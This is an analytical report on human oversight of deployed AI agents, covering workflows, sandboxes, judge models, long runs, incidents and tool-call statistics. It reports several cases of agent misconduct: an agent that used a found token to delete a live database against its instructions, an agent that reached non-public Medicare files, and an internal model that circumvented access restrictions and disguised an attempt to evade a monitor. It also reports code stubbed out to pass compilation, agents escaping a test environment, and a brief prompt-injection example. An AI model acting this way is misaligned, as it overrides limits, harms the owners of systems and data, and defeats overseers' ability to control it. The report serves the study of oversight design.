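The interviews are more informative than the step count about where people get involved. Sixteen of the 20 agents followed a workflow that the team had set in advance. The insurance agent, for example, looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks. It completes each stage on its own but can't change the sequence. Pan and colleagues see this as teams adapting existing business processes. If so, the number of steps may depend as much on the old procedure as on what teams think an agent can handle.

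Six teams made their agents read-only. One such agent investigates incidents in live software systems. The team put a layer of software between the agent and those systems, so the agent sees only a simplified version of the tools. It diagnoses the problem and writes a report for engineers, who decide what to do and make any changes themselves. The number of steps in an investigation therefore makes little difference to the live systems. The remaining danger is a convincing but wrong diagnosis, which can't be detected by counting steps.

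Other agents can make changes, but only in a sandbox, an isolated copy where mistakes don't affect the real system. One of them moves programs to a newer version of Spark, a system for processing large amounts of data. It writes and tests its changes in the sandbox, and the code can be merged only after it passes automated checks.

The same Spark agent was the only one of the 20 that could explore freely, without a set workflow. The team could allow this because the sandbox contained the damage and the tests exposed many of the errors. Judging risk by step count alone would probably make this agent look like the riskiest in the study and make an agent that sends refunds after two steps look safe.

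Restricting agents' permissions was less dependable than isolating them. One team tried to give its agent the same access rights as the person using it, but found that the agent could get around the restrictions when tools and documents had conflicting permissions.

Agents that deal with outside customers had some of the tightest controls, including fixed sequences of actions and mandatory human approval at critical steps. Whether approval is required depends on what the agent is about to do, not on how many steps it has taken.

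Seven teams had a second model judge the agent's answers during live use, always alongside human review. If the judge's confidence is above a threshold, the answer goes through automatically; otherwise it goes to an expert. Experts also check a random sample of the answers that go through automatically, for example 5%.

Suppose the agent produces 1,000 answers a day and the judge is confident about 800. The experts then review the other 200 plus a sample of 40 from the 800, and 760 answers go out unread. The sample lets the team estimate how often the judge is confident but wrong. This team would have no fixed interval between checkpoints, so a hundred answers in a row might go out unread, or an expert might see three in a row.

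### Whether the limits will last

Pan and colleagues suggest that human involvement could remain a deliberate design principle rather than a temporary restriction that teams drop when models improve. In many of the systems they studied, people supply expertise and make the final decision, so the agent's job was always to help an expert work faster. They would like more research on agents that work well under supervision, since so much current research aims at greater autonomy.

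It is plausible that limiting agents to a few steps helps them succeed, but *Measuring Agents in Production* provides only limited support for this. The plain-language summary on the paper's ICML page goes further and describes the best agents as "deliberately simple". Showing that would require comparing them with agents that failed. If two-thirds of failed agents also stopped within ten steps, the limit would have had little to do with success.

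Pan and colleagues compare deployed agents with the full set of 89 answers about steps, which includes prototypes and research systems. Agents in the full set can take more steps before user input, from which Pan and colleagues infer that teams experiment with autonomy and then reduce it for production. But they didn't follow the same agents over time. The prototypes of 2025 could also have been more ambitious because their builders started later, with better models, and some may since have gone into production with the same autonomy.

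Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, read the ten-step figure as a sign of "genuine capability limitations". They work at Surge AI, which sells training environments for AI models, so it has a commercial interest in finding gaps that training could close. They tested models on 150 customer-support tasks at a simulated online shop for computer parts, with no limit on tool calls. The best model in the December 2025 round, GPT-5.2, still failed about 40% of the tasks.

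Stronger models avoid some of these failures. Three models searched for graphics cards from "Vortex Labs", got no results because the database spelled the name as one word, and concluded that the shop didn't stock them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated the empty result as suspect and searched another way. If step limits exist because of mistakes like this, teams should relax them as they switch to stronger models.

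Other failures have no obvious connection to run length. Ritchie and colleagues asked GPT-5 which support tickets should be reclassified as returns. One customer wanted a refund for something her son had bought without permission, and mentioned that the package had arrived. Refunding a delivered item means a return, but GPT-5 found the ticket and didn't flag it. A checkpoint every ten steps might never have occurred in such a short task, and a person would have caught the mistake only by comparing the final list with the tickets. The experiment didn't vary the number of steps or include human checkpoints, so it can't show that agents start to need help at ten steps.

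It is also dated as an explanation of current practice. Pan and colleagues finished collecting their data before GPT-5.2 came out, and stronger models have followed. The Codex records show that people were handing over much larger coding jobs by May 2026. If the survey were repeated today, the coding agents in it would probably run longer.

It's harder to guess what the insurance team would say. A better model might make fewer mistakes on claims, but the team would have to wait just as long to see the losses and delayed approvals that reveal them. The team could reasonably keep asking experts to check the claims until it had enough results to know how often the new model was wrong. How many steps the agent takes before that check is a separate decision and could change much faster.

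## Case reports: runs of hours and days, and runs that went wrong

The usage logs contain little about runs of a day or longer. Even in Jellyfish's data, which has the longest turns, only about one turn in a thousand lasts more than 90 minutes. Most information about longer runs comes from individual accounts, usually by someone at the company that ran the agent or the one that sells it.

A single account can show that an agent can work for two days or delete a company's database, but not how often either happens. Suppose 1,000 companies each leave a coding agent alone for a weekend, and 50 of them get something useful. Those 50 have a story to tell at a conference, and most of the other 950 will keep quiet. A reader who came across five success stories couldn't tell whether 50 companies had succeeded or 950. News coverage has the opposite bias, because a deleted database makes headlines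 and a routine job that went fine doesn't.

### Four long runs

The marketing agency Monks lets coding agents work on its own software for a day and a half or longer, according to Digiday's *At S4 Capital’s Monks, agents can run autonomously, unsupervised for days*. Nuro, a self-driving technology company, has research agents that work overnight, according to Anthropic's announcement that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code. OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* describes how an employee had Codex build a design tool from scratch. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) explains how he used Claude to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig into Rust.

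| Run | Reported duration | Access | Automatic checks | When a person next looked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monks | 36 to 48 hours, sometimes several days | The agency's own software | Tests against written requirements; agents review each other | Not stated |
| Nuro | Overnight, hours not stated | Not stated | Evaluation scores; auto mode's classifier | In the morning |
| Codex | About 25 hours | "Full access", starting from an empty repository | Tests and other checks at every milestone | Not stated |
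| Bun | 11 days, in about 50 workflows | A separate branch of the code, on a rented server | Two AI reviewers per change; compiler; full test suite | During the work, on most days |

The figures for Monks come from Wesley ter Haar, its chief AI and revenue officer, who told Digiday that agents had worked for 36 to 48 hours without making mistakes. He may be right, but the article doesn't say how many such runs there were, who checked the code or what he would count as a mistake. He also has reasons to be enthusiastic. Monks' parent company, S4 Capital, has cut about 800 jobs in a year, and he talked about long unsupervised runs on its August earnings call. A client will also move its social media work onto a similar setup early in 2027.

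Anthropic doesn't say how long Nuro's agents run. If an engineer starts an agent at 6 p.m. and reviews its work at 9 a.m., nobody has checked the work for 15 hours, but the agent may have finished by 8 p.m. The same announcement mentions a team at Adobe whose agents build and check pricing and promotional pages for more than 90 countries, but it gives no run time for them either. Both are customer stories in a product announcement. They are decent evidence that companies use agents this way, but poor evidence of how well it works.

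According to OpenAI's account of the Codex run, the agent used GPT-5.3-Codex and produced about 30,000 lines of code, or 20 lines a minute. It worked from a written specification and a plan divided into milestones, with instructions to repair any failed check before moving on. It also kept a status file so the employee could leave for hours and still work out what had happened.

OpenAI, which sells Codex, calls this run an experiment rather than a production rollout and says the resulting tool wasn't production-ready. The run is good evidence that an agent could keep making progress for a day on a project with no users and no existing code to damage. Osmani notes that Anthropic had already claimed more than 30 hours of autonomous coding in internal tests in autumn 2025.

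### How much of the eleven days was unattended

Sumner's project is the longest of the four, and its account describes the closest supervision. In a typical workflow, one instance of Claude wrote or repaired some code, two others looked for faults, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the change, without the author's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. At peak, 64 instances worked at once.

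For most of the 11 days, Sumner read the output himself and had Claude adjust the workflows when he saw a problem. About two minutes into the main translation job, the agents began to interfere with one another's unsaved work, and he had Claude ban the commands responsible. Later, when he asked for code that would compile, Claude replaced some of the faulty functions with empty stand-ins, which compile but do nothing. He gave the reviewers a stricter rule about workarounds, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

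The whole project therefore took eleven days, and its longest unattended run was shorter. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* breaks the work into stages, including about two days of translation and about 12 hours of fixing compiler errors. A stage is closer to what most people mean by a run, but Sumner doesn't say how long the longest stretch without his input was, even within a stage.

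Sumner's hourly log shows that the agents saved 960 changes between midnight and 6 a.m. Pacific time on May 6, so they worked at night, though he may have been awake too. On Sunday, May 10, they saved only 55, compared with 58 in the project's busiest minute. Sumner writes at one point that 64 instances ran for 11 days, which would be almost 17,000 agent-hours if they ran continuously. The real total was probably lower, unless dozens of agents worked that Sunday without saving much.

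Before he merged the new code, Sumner confirmed that the whole test suite, with about a million checks, passed on every platform and that the tests were really running. He couldn't have read all of the roughly one million lines the change added, because at 1,000 lines an hour that would take about 1,000 hours, nearly four times the length of the project. He read a lot of the code and otherwise checked that the AI reviewers were catching the right things.

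On May 14 Sumner was confident enough to merge the new version but not to release it. It reached Claude Code users in June. He counts 19 known regressions, things that worked before the translation but not after it, and says his team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an Anthropic model that wasn't yet public, so his account is also good advertising for the company. Anthropic scheduled him to talk about it at a developer event in Japan. But he discloses all this and describes the false starts, and outsiders can check some of the result. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside the Claude Code program. The names confirm that Anthropic ships the translated version, but they don't show how closely anyone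 watched the agents that wrote it.

The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, or $15,000 a day. At that rate, an agent that spends a night working on the wrong thing is expensive even if it does no damage, which is a good reason to check on it often.

### What the long runs share

In all four cases, software could test the work, so the agents could find many of their own mistakes without waiting for a person. Bun's test suite didn't depend on the language Bun was written in, so Sumner could run the old tests on the new code. Nuro's agents had a score to improve, Monks' had written requirements, and Codex had its milestone checks.

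As far as the accounts show, the agents also worked where mistakes could do little harm to anyone else. Sumner's agents worked on a branch, and Codex had no existing product to break. But instructions weren't always enough to contain the work. Some of Bun's tests put a heavy load on the computer, so Sumner used the operating system to limit their memory and processor use. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

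At Bun and Nuro, a person then decided whether to accept the result. Monks may well do the same, but Digiday doesn't say so.

A long interval between checkpoints risks little under these conditions. If an agent goes wrong in the first hour of a 15-hour night, the company loses only a night's computing and perhaps an engineer's morning, because nothing takes effect until someone merges the pull request. The merge checkpoint protects users, so adding hourly checks would mostly save money.

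Automatic tests can miss what the person wanted, as the empty functions in Bun showed. An agent told to raise a score may also raise it without improving anything, and the reviewer has to notice this the next morning. Osmani warns that models tend to grade their own work too generously and that auditing 24 hours of agent activity takes a lot of human time.

Monks is adapting its setup from software to social media and performance marketing, where agents would respond to trends and comments, and engagement data would serve as the test. But engagement data only arrives after the public has seen the post, so it can't stop a bad post the way a test suite can stop bad code. Monks has also found that when marketers ask agents for bolder ideas, perhaps five out of 50 are usable, and finding those five can take too long to be worth it.

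### A database deleted in nine seconds

In April 2026, Jer Crane, founder of the car rental software company PocketOS, gave a coding agent a routine job in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, ran into a problem with its login credentials. According to Gizmochina, it then searched the code, found an access token in a separate file and used it to delete a storage volume.

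The volume belonged to the live database. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the same request wiped the backups and that the outage lasted 30 hours.

Checking on the agent more often would have been very unlikely to help. Someone who looked every ten minutes would have had about a 1.5% chance of looking during those nine seconds, and would then have had to react. A checkpoint every ten steps would have worked only if one fell just before the deletion. Crane might have caught the agent earlier, while it was searching for another credential, but only if he had been watching.

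A safeguard on the deletion itself would have been much more reliable. The cloud provider, Railway, could have required a person to confirm it, or the token could have lacked permission to delete live data. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* blames weak protection against destructive actions, poor separation between environments and the lack of an independent backup, none of which relates to how long the agent ran.

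*AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports that the agent had written instructions not to run destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked. Fortune (2025) reports that an agent from the coding platform Replit also deleted a live database in July 2025, along with data on more than 1,200 executives, while the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying it out during a declared code freeze. In both cases a person had already refused the permission that an approval prompt would have requested, but the software didn't enforce that refusal.

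Most of what is public about PocketOS comes from Crane, who lost data and had a strong incentive to blame his suppliers. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that Railway, which has the opposite incentive, said it had restored the data from its own backups. If so, the deletion was reversible, but only because of backups that Crane didn't seem to be counting on.

Crane afterwards asked the agent to explain itself, and it wrote that it had guessed instead of checking. This much-quoted confession is weak evidence about the cause, because a model can write a plausible one whether or not it describes what happened inside the model.

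### Non-public files on an Australian Medicare portal

The agent in the second case was part of OpenAI's own research. BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* describes a training exercise in which models answered questions about Australian health data and government spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

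The agent was assigned to research medical spending. Early on June 19, Australian time, it tried and failed to get non-public data from one government body. It then gained access to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance programme, retrieved public and non-public files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records or personal information. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so this isn't evidence of how a customer's research agent would behave.

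OpenAI's security team had documented the access by August 12, up to 54 days after it happened, following a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI emailed the Australian government 29 days later, on September 10. The email went to a public inbox for security tips, where staff noticed it after almost 36 hours. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), the government is also investigating why its own systems failed to detect the breach.

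The number of runs kept people from looking at this one sooner. If a person needed one minute for each of a billion runs, the work would take about 1,900 years. At that scale, people can't check the runs more often themselves and can only look at what automated monitoring picks out. The time of day wasn't the obstacle, since the access took place at around 11 a.m. to noon in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based.

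Faster automated detection might have stopped the run before it reached the Medicare portal, because the agent had already tried and failed to get non-public data elsewhere. Even an alert after the access would have cut months from the delay.

Narrower permissions would have been the more dependable remedy. The agent only needed to read published pages, but this limit is harder to enforce than it sounds, because the servers it requests those pages from may also hold private files.

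Both sides have an interest in how people see the case. OpenAI benefits from the emphasis on patient records, because the agent apparently never reached them. Information Age notes that the incident has helped the Australian government argue for AI safety legislation in 2027. The released correspondence makes the dates fairly reliable, but the account of what the agent did still comes largely from OpenAI.

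### The internal model OpenAI paused and restored

The third case involves a model that OpenAI built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI gave some of its own staff access to it. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model often kept trying when it ran into a restriction, whereas earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user.

In one test of its research ability, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its user told it to post the results only to Slack, the company's internal chat. The contest's instructions said to open a pull request on GitHub, so the model spent about an hour finding a way around the restrictions on outside access and then opened one. OpenAI quickly closed the pull request, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it.

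This is the only one of the three failures where a shorter interval between checks could plausibly have worked. A person who looked after 30 minutes might have seen the model trying to reach a site it had no permission to use, but they would also have had to understand what they were seeing. Another of OpenAI's examples suggests that this can be difficult. An automatic check blocked the model's attempt to get other systems' private solutions, and the model disguised its next attempt so that the check wouldn't recognise it. OpenAI points out that each step can look acceptable on its own while the sequence leads to a result nobody would approve.

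If that is right, asking for approval at every action could make this kind of failure harder to spot. A reviewer who looks at 200 separate requests for a few seconds each sees their overall purpose less clearly than one who reads the whole history once. More frequent checkpoints would help only if the reviewer also saw the history before each request.

OpenAI paused internal access to the model. It turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions better over long runs, which its models had been bad at. It also added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false. This human check happens when the monitor raises an alarm rather than at fixed intervals.

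To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, but OpenAI gives no number. It judged the missed actions to be low in severity. One was a command that would have shut down every process the model was allowed to stop on its machine, and it had no effect only because it timed out.

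OpenAI then restored limited access and wrote on July 20 that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. This is reassuring only to the extent that the monitoring works. In October, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal system earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, and that the two groups haven't verified this.

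OpenAI chose which incidents to publish, and a story in which it finds a problem, pauses and fixes it makes the company look good. One employee argued that OpenAI's decision to take down a popular system, even though this slowed its own progress, bodes well for safety. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes him in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, is glad that OpenAI paused but thinks it a bad sign that this counts as good news. He compares repeatedly patching the latest problem to sitting on a time bomb. The replay can't settle this disagreement, because it tested the safeguards on the kinds of failure that OpenAI already knew about.

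### The later pauses

OpenAI stopped more of its agents' work later in the year. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) links one pause to a July security evaluation in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into other companies' systems. The evaluation was not an ordinary deployment. OpenAI also paused runs in its research clusters in which its most advanced models could execute code, and says raising its security standards has meant great cost and delay.

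After the July incident, OpenAI set time limits for responding to alarms. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. For a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm; otherwise, they should pause the activity. The rule covers training and evaluation runs in which OpenAI's more capable models use tools, and later also other tool use by GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

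In the slowest case, then, an agent could continue for an hour after the first sign of trouble. That would have been a huge improvement in the Medicare case, where detection took weeks, but borderline for the model that needed an hour to get around its restrictions, and about 400 times too slow for PocketOS. Fast detection can limit damage that builds gradually, but deletions need a check before they run.

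In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that internal use and training resumed on October 1, with training done without internet access.

By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Dividing that number by the billions of runs under review wouldn't give a failure rate, because one organisation may have had many incidents and the review may have missed others. Training runs also differ too much from customers' use to stand in for it.

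These pauses applied to OpenAI's own research and internal use, so they don't show that its customers began to supervise their agents more closely. The remedy may not work for deployed agents either, because a model can train without the internet, but an agent that searches the web or answers customers' emails needs outside access.

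## Tool-call records: read-only work and irreversible actions

PocketOS lost its live database to a single tool call, while the agent in the Medicare case mostly retrieved files. The best evidence of how often agents make each kind of call is in Anthropic's February 2026 study. Part of the study uses a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from agents that thousands of customers built on Anthropic's models.

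Anthropic found that 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. In 73% of calls, a person appeared to be involved in some way. About 8,000 calls, or 0.8%, appeared to be irreversible.

### How Anthropic labelled the calls

Claude made these judgements by reading each call together with its context, including the conversation so far and the system prompt, which holds the customer's standing instructions to the agent. It could also answer that it couldn't tell from the context. The researchers couldn't read customers' data for privacy reasons, so they checked Claude's labels against internal data where possible.

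In these checks, Claude was nearly always right when it found that no person was involved, but it sometimes reported involvement when there was none. A transcript can contain a person's words even though that person isn't steering the agent. For example, an agent that screens forum comments overnight handles human writing in every call and may have nobody supervising it. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as an upper bound.

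The bound covers only what Claude could see, so it leaves out any later review by the customer's staff. Involvement "in some way" is much broader than approval, so the 73% isn't the share of calls that people approved.

Labelling mistakes matter even more for irreversible calls because there are so few of them. In a random sample of almost a million calls, chance would shift the 0.8% figure by only about 0.02 percentage points. But if Claude wrongly labelled one in 200 reversible calls as irreversible, those errors would make up about 0.5 of the 0.8 percentage points. Claude probably missed some irreversible calls too, since the context won't always show whether a backup exists. The figure is good evidence that irreversible calls are a small minority, but it isn't precise enough to distinguish a true share of 0.4% from one of 1.5%.

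The sample also gives more weight to agents that make many calls. An agent that edits files 500 times in an afternoon counts 500 times as much as one that sends a single contract. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, where most edits are easy to undo.

tianpan.co's *When the Agent Asks Forgiveness Instead of Permission* (2026), a practitioner's article, claims that most tools in a customer-facing agent have effects that spread or are hard to undo. This could be true even if the 0.8% is right. A support agent might have ten tools, six of them with irreversible effects, and still spend nearly all its calls looking up orders.

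### From single calls to whole runs

Because Anthropic can't reliably link customers' requests to one another, it knows that roughly one call in 125 appeared irreversible but not how many runs contained such a call. If every call had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, the chance of at least one in a run of 100 calls would be

1 − 0.992^100 ≈ 0.55

or about 55%. For a turn of ten calls, which is typical of coding agents, it would be about 8%. A run of 1,000 calls would almost certainly include one.

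The calls aren't independent, though. An agent that emails customers may take an irreversible action every few calls, while one that edits code in a sandbox may never take any. Suppose 1,000 runs of 100 calls each include 800 irreversible calls, or 0.8%. If 20 runs by an email agent contain 40 each, only 2% of runs include an irreversible action. If 800 runs contain one each, 80% do. The 55% is therefore an illustration, not an estimate for any real agent.

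Irreversible actions also tend to come at particular points in a run. An agent that prepares a newsletter might make 60 calls to gather material and write the text, then send it to 10,000 people with the 61st. As with the PocketOS deletion, one check just before that call would be more useful than a check after every tenth call.

Someone who reviews calls one at a time can also miss an irreversible result. If an agent deletes either the original data or its backup, the deleted copy can be recreated from the other one, but if it deletes both, the data is lost.

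The three percentages also don't show whether people were involved in the irreversible calls. About 27% of all calls had no apparent human involvement, and that group could include anywhere from none to all of the irreversible ones.

### Human involvement in complex tasks

People were less involved in harder work. Anthropic found some apparent human involvement in 87% of calls on minimal-complexity tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% of calls on high-complexity tasks, such as writing a compiler or finding previously unknown security flaws.

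Anthropic suggests two reasons. First, approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. At 20 seconds per approval, a job with five calls takes less than two minutes of a person's time, but a job with 500 calls takes almost three hours. Second, complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more independence in Claude Code. The second reason is a guess, because Anthropic can't measure users' experience in the customer data.

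Model testing could also explain some of the difference. People often test models by having them write a compiler or search for security flaws, and tests often run with nobody present. The labels don't distinguish tests from production use. If many of the complex calls were tests, the 67% would understate how closely companies supervise complex work for real users.

Claude also scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 means a mistake would have no consequences, and 10 means it could cause substantial harm. A higher autonomy score means the agent seems to be operating more independently. Anthropic grouped similar calls and averaged their scores. It considers the scores more useful for comparing actions than as absolute measurements.

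Retrieving patients' medical records scored 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy. Sending meeting reminders automatically scored 1.7 for risk and 7.6 for autonomy. So a read-only action received a much higher risk score than one that can't be undone. This seems reasonable, because showing medical records to the wrong person can do far more harm than sending an unwanted reminder.

Autonomous cryptocurrency trading scored 7.7 for autonomy but only 2.2 for risk, though Anthropic can't tell whether the trades were real or simulated. The highest risk score listed, 6.0, went to calls that hid code for stealing access keys, and Anthropic believes many calls like these were security evaluations. Most groups of calls scored low for risk, but Anthropic left out groups with too few calls or customers, so a rare and dangerous use could be missing.

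### Research agents that only read

Deep-research products are probably the most familiar agents that mainly read. The user asks a question, and the agent searches, opens sources, searches again, and then writes a report with citations. OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT* explains that the agent can also use connected apps, such as Google Drive, but only through their read actions.

Most of these runs last minutes. According to Google's *Use Deep Research in Gemini Apps*, a report usually takes 5 to 10 minutes, or longer if it is complex. Kimi, a chatbot from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, takes 10 to 25 minutes, according to its *Deep Research FAQ*. Users of the legal database Westlaw choose 3, 7 or 10 minutes of "agent time", according to Thomson Reuters' *Run a Deep Research query*. When companies build such agents into their own software, a run can take "several minutes" according to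 Google's *Gemini Deep Research agent*, or "tens of minutes" according to OpenAI's *Deep research*.

These are the makers' figures for typical runs, and they don't show how long the slowest ones take. They are similar to the 5 to 30 minutes that Convergence India's *OpenAI's deep research* reported for OpenAI's original product, released in early 2025.

Google also offers a more thorough version, Deep Research Max. The Decoder's *Google launches Deep Research and Deep Research Max agents* reports that Google recommends it for jobs like investigating a company overnight, with the report ready by morning. As with Nuro's overnight agents, it may not run all night.

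A long run may also be stuck. On Google's developer forum in May 2026, users reported research jobs that stayed "in progress" for more than an hour or never finished. One reported a bug that increased the input from 70,000 to 19 million tokens, the small pieces of text that companies charge for. Checking on the job after an hour could have saved money, even though the agent wasn't changing anything.

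The limits on these products seem to have little to do with how long the agent can safely run unsupervised. Thomson Reuters recommends three minutes for a brief overview of a simple issue and ten for a report with arguments and authority on both sides. OpenAI lets developers cap the number of tool calls and describes the cap as the main way to control cost and delay.

People are mostly involved at the beginning and the end. In ChatGPT, the user can edit the research plan before the agent starts and interrupt the agent later to change the focus or the sources. Gemini users can also edit the plan, then leave and wait for a notification. Developers who use OpenAI's research models directly get no planning step unless they add one, because the model starts on the prompt it receives without asking for missing information.

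When the agent finishes, a person should check whether its sources are reliable and current and whether they support its claims. Coursera's *What Is ChatGPT Deep Research?* recommends locating the cited studies and comparing important facts with the original data. Citations help much less with finding omissions, because they show only what the agent used. OpenAI includes an activity history with each report, which at least lets the user see how the research progressed.

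This review can take much longer than the run. If an agent writes a report with 60 citations in ten minutes, and each citation takes two minutes to check, the reader needs two hours to check them all. Many readers will probably check only the claims that affect their decision.

### How reading can do harm

An agent can expose a confidential file's contents just by reading it, even though the file doesn't change. An office assistant with a manager's access rights might quote the salary list in its answer to a junior employee. Even an agent with no tool for sending messages can leak information, because its searches go to a search provider and its page requests go to whoever runs the website. If it reads a secret merger plan and then searches for the two companies' names together, the search gives outsiders a clue about the merger.

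Research agents increasingly combine private and public sources. Google says in its announcement of *Deep Research Max* that it is working with the financial data providers FactSet, S&P Global and PitchBook so that shared customers can connect their data to the agent. A call that the software classifies as read-only can have an irreversible effect if it leaks confidential information, because nobody can reliably get that information back.

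The text an agent reads may also contain hostile instructions, an attack known as prompt injection. For example, a supplier could hide a sentence in its web page telling AI agents to recommend it above all competitors. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) points out that an agent is more likely to encounter such instructions on the open web, and that it can act on them only if it has suitable tools. An agent without a payment tool can't send the attacker money, but it can still write a biased report or leak private data by including it in the address of a page it requests.

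A read-only agent can also cause harm by being wrong. If a legal research agent misses a recent ruling, a lawyer may build a case on an overturned rule. Every call in the agent's log would still be read-only, because the lawyer took the damaging action afterwards. The important checkpoint here is a review of the agent's report before the lawyer acts on it. Checking the agent every few minutes while it reads would do little to replace that review.

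Some actions that look like reading also change things. A link in an email may confirm an order or cancel a subscription as soon as someone opens it. An agent that opens every link in an inbox to summarise the contents could do both.

### Tools for reading and tools for acting

Stein, who works at the UK government's AI Security Institute, also measured the mix of tools that developers make for agents. The study covers 177,436 public tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the main open standard for connecting agents to other software. Developers publish the tools in packages called MCP servers, many of which contain several tools.

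Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted the tools into three groups: perception tools, which read data; reasoning tools, which analyse it; and action tools, which change something outside the agent. Human reviewers agreed with its choice 81% of the time.

| Kind of tool | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | 36.0% | 64.8% |

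Developers have published more tools for reading than for acting, but tools for acting rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Stein attributes the increase mainly to general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a computer.

Stein, however, estimates tool use from downloads rather than actual calls, counting each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it. If a server has six action tools and four perception tools, an agent that installs it and only reads still adds six uses to the action total. Download figures were available for only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers, and Stein warns that the figures may mostly reflect what developers are trying out, not what companies use routinely.

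These limitations help explain how 65% of downloads can be for action tools while only 0.8% of Anthropic's sampled calls appeared irreversible. Action tools also include file editors, whose changes are usually reversible. An agent may read ten files before it edits one, so most of its calls can be reads even if it has many action tools.

General-purpose tools make it harder to judge an agent by what it has installed. A browser can open a news article or place an order, and Stein notes that it can download malware as easily as a file the agent needs. A company that gives its agent a browser for research could wrongly believe the agent is read-only.

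The number of servers with payment tools rose about 34-fold, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. The total number of public tools grew about 36-fold over the same period, so payment tools seem to have grown roughly in step with the rest. Stein also finds that tools for high-stakes occupations typically handle the less risky tasks in those occupations. Medical tools, for example, process images but don't authorise prescriptions.

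### Which actions can be undone

An action tool might fix a typo or transfer money, so the label is little help in deciding where a person should step in. tianpan.co recommends that each tool's definition include how reversible its actions are. In its example, an agent updates a customer record and overwrites the only copy of the old value. By the time anyone notices, other systems may already have used the new value to assign sales territories or produce statistics.

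In that example, the change becomes harder to undo as time passes, so the interval between checkpoints matters a lot. If the other systems copy the record every night, a review at 5 p.m. could catch the mistake while it is still easy to fix, but a review the next morning would be too late.

A label on the tool can't settle every case, because some of the same tool's actions may be much harder to undo than others. Bashmatica's *How Marketers Are Scaling With AI in 2026*, an opinion newsletter, describes a similar problem with approval buttons. An agent works through several actions, including sending a contract for signature, but the business owner sees one "approve" button for all of them. Once the contract goes out, the other company receives a notification and can sign at any time.

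Phone calls also can't be undone. Shivam's *Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous* describes a test at Meta in which human contractors make calls that the company's Muse agent can't complete. An employee warned that a single bug could pass unnecessary information to the contractors. The contractors do part of the agent's job, which adds a privacy risk and doesn't necessarily give anyone a chance to review the agent's decisions.

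The table sorts ten common actions, starting with the easiest to undo. The middle column assumes an ordinary business setting.

| Action | Usual answer | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Read a public web page | Nothing to undo | The link confirms an order, or the address contains private data |
| Search internal documents | Nothing to undo | The agent shows the contents to someone without access rights |
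| Edit a source file | Reversible | No earlier version exists |
| Merge a code change | Reversible | The change goes live and charges customers the wrong amount |
| Overwrite a field in a customer record | Reversible only if the system keeps old values | Other systems have already used the new value |
| Issue a refund | Hard to reverse | The payment is still pending, or the account is a test account |
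| Send a contract for signature | Hard to reverse | The sender withdraws it before anyone signs, though the recipient may have read it |
| Delete a database | Irreversible without a backup | A separate, working backup exists |
| Email a customer | Irreversible | The software saves a draft or delays sending |
| Phone a business | Irreversible | The call goes to a test line |

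## Product defaults and published guidance: where human checkpoints are placed

Claude Code and Codex both let an agent edit files in the project folder without asking, and both check most actions that reach beyond it. By default, a classifier now does most of this checking in Claude Code, while in Codex the user does it. (The details about Codex come from OpenAI's documentation of May 2026. OpenAI has since released a newer version of the automatic reviewer that Codex users can choose instead.)

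### One job under four settings

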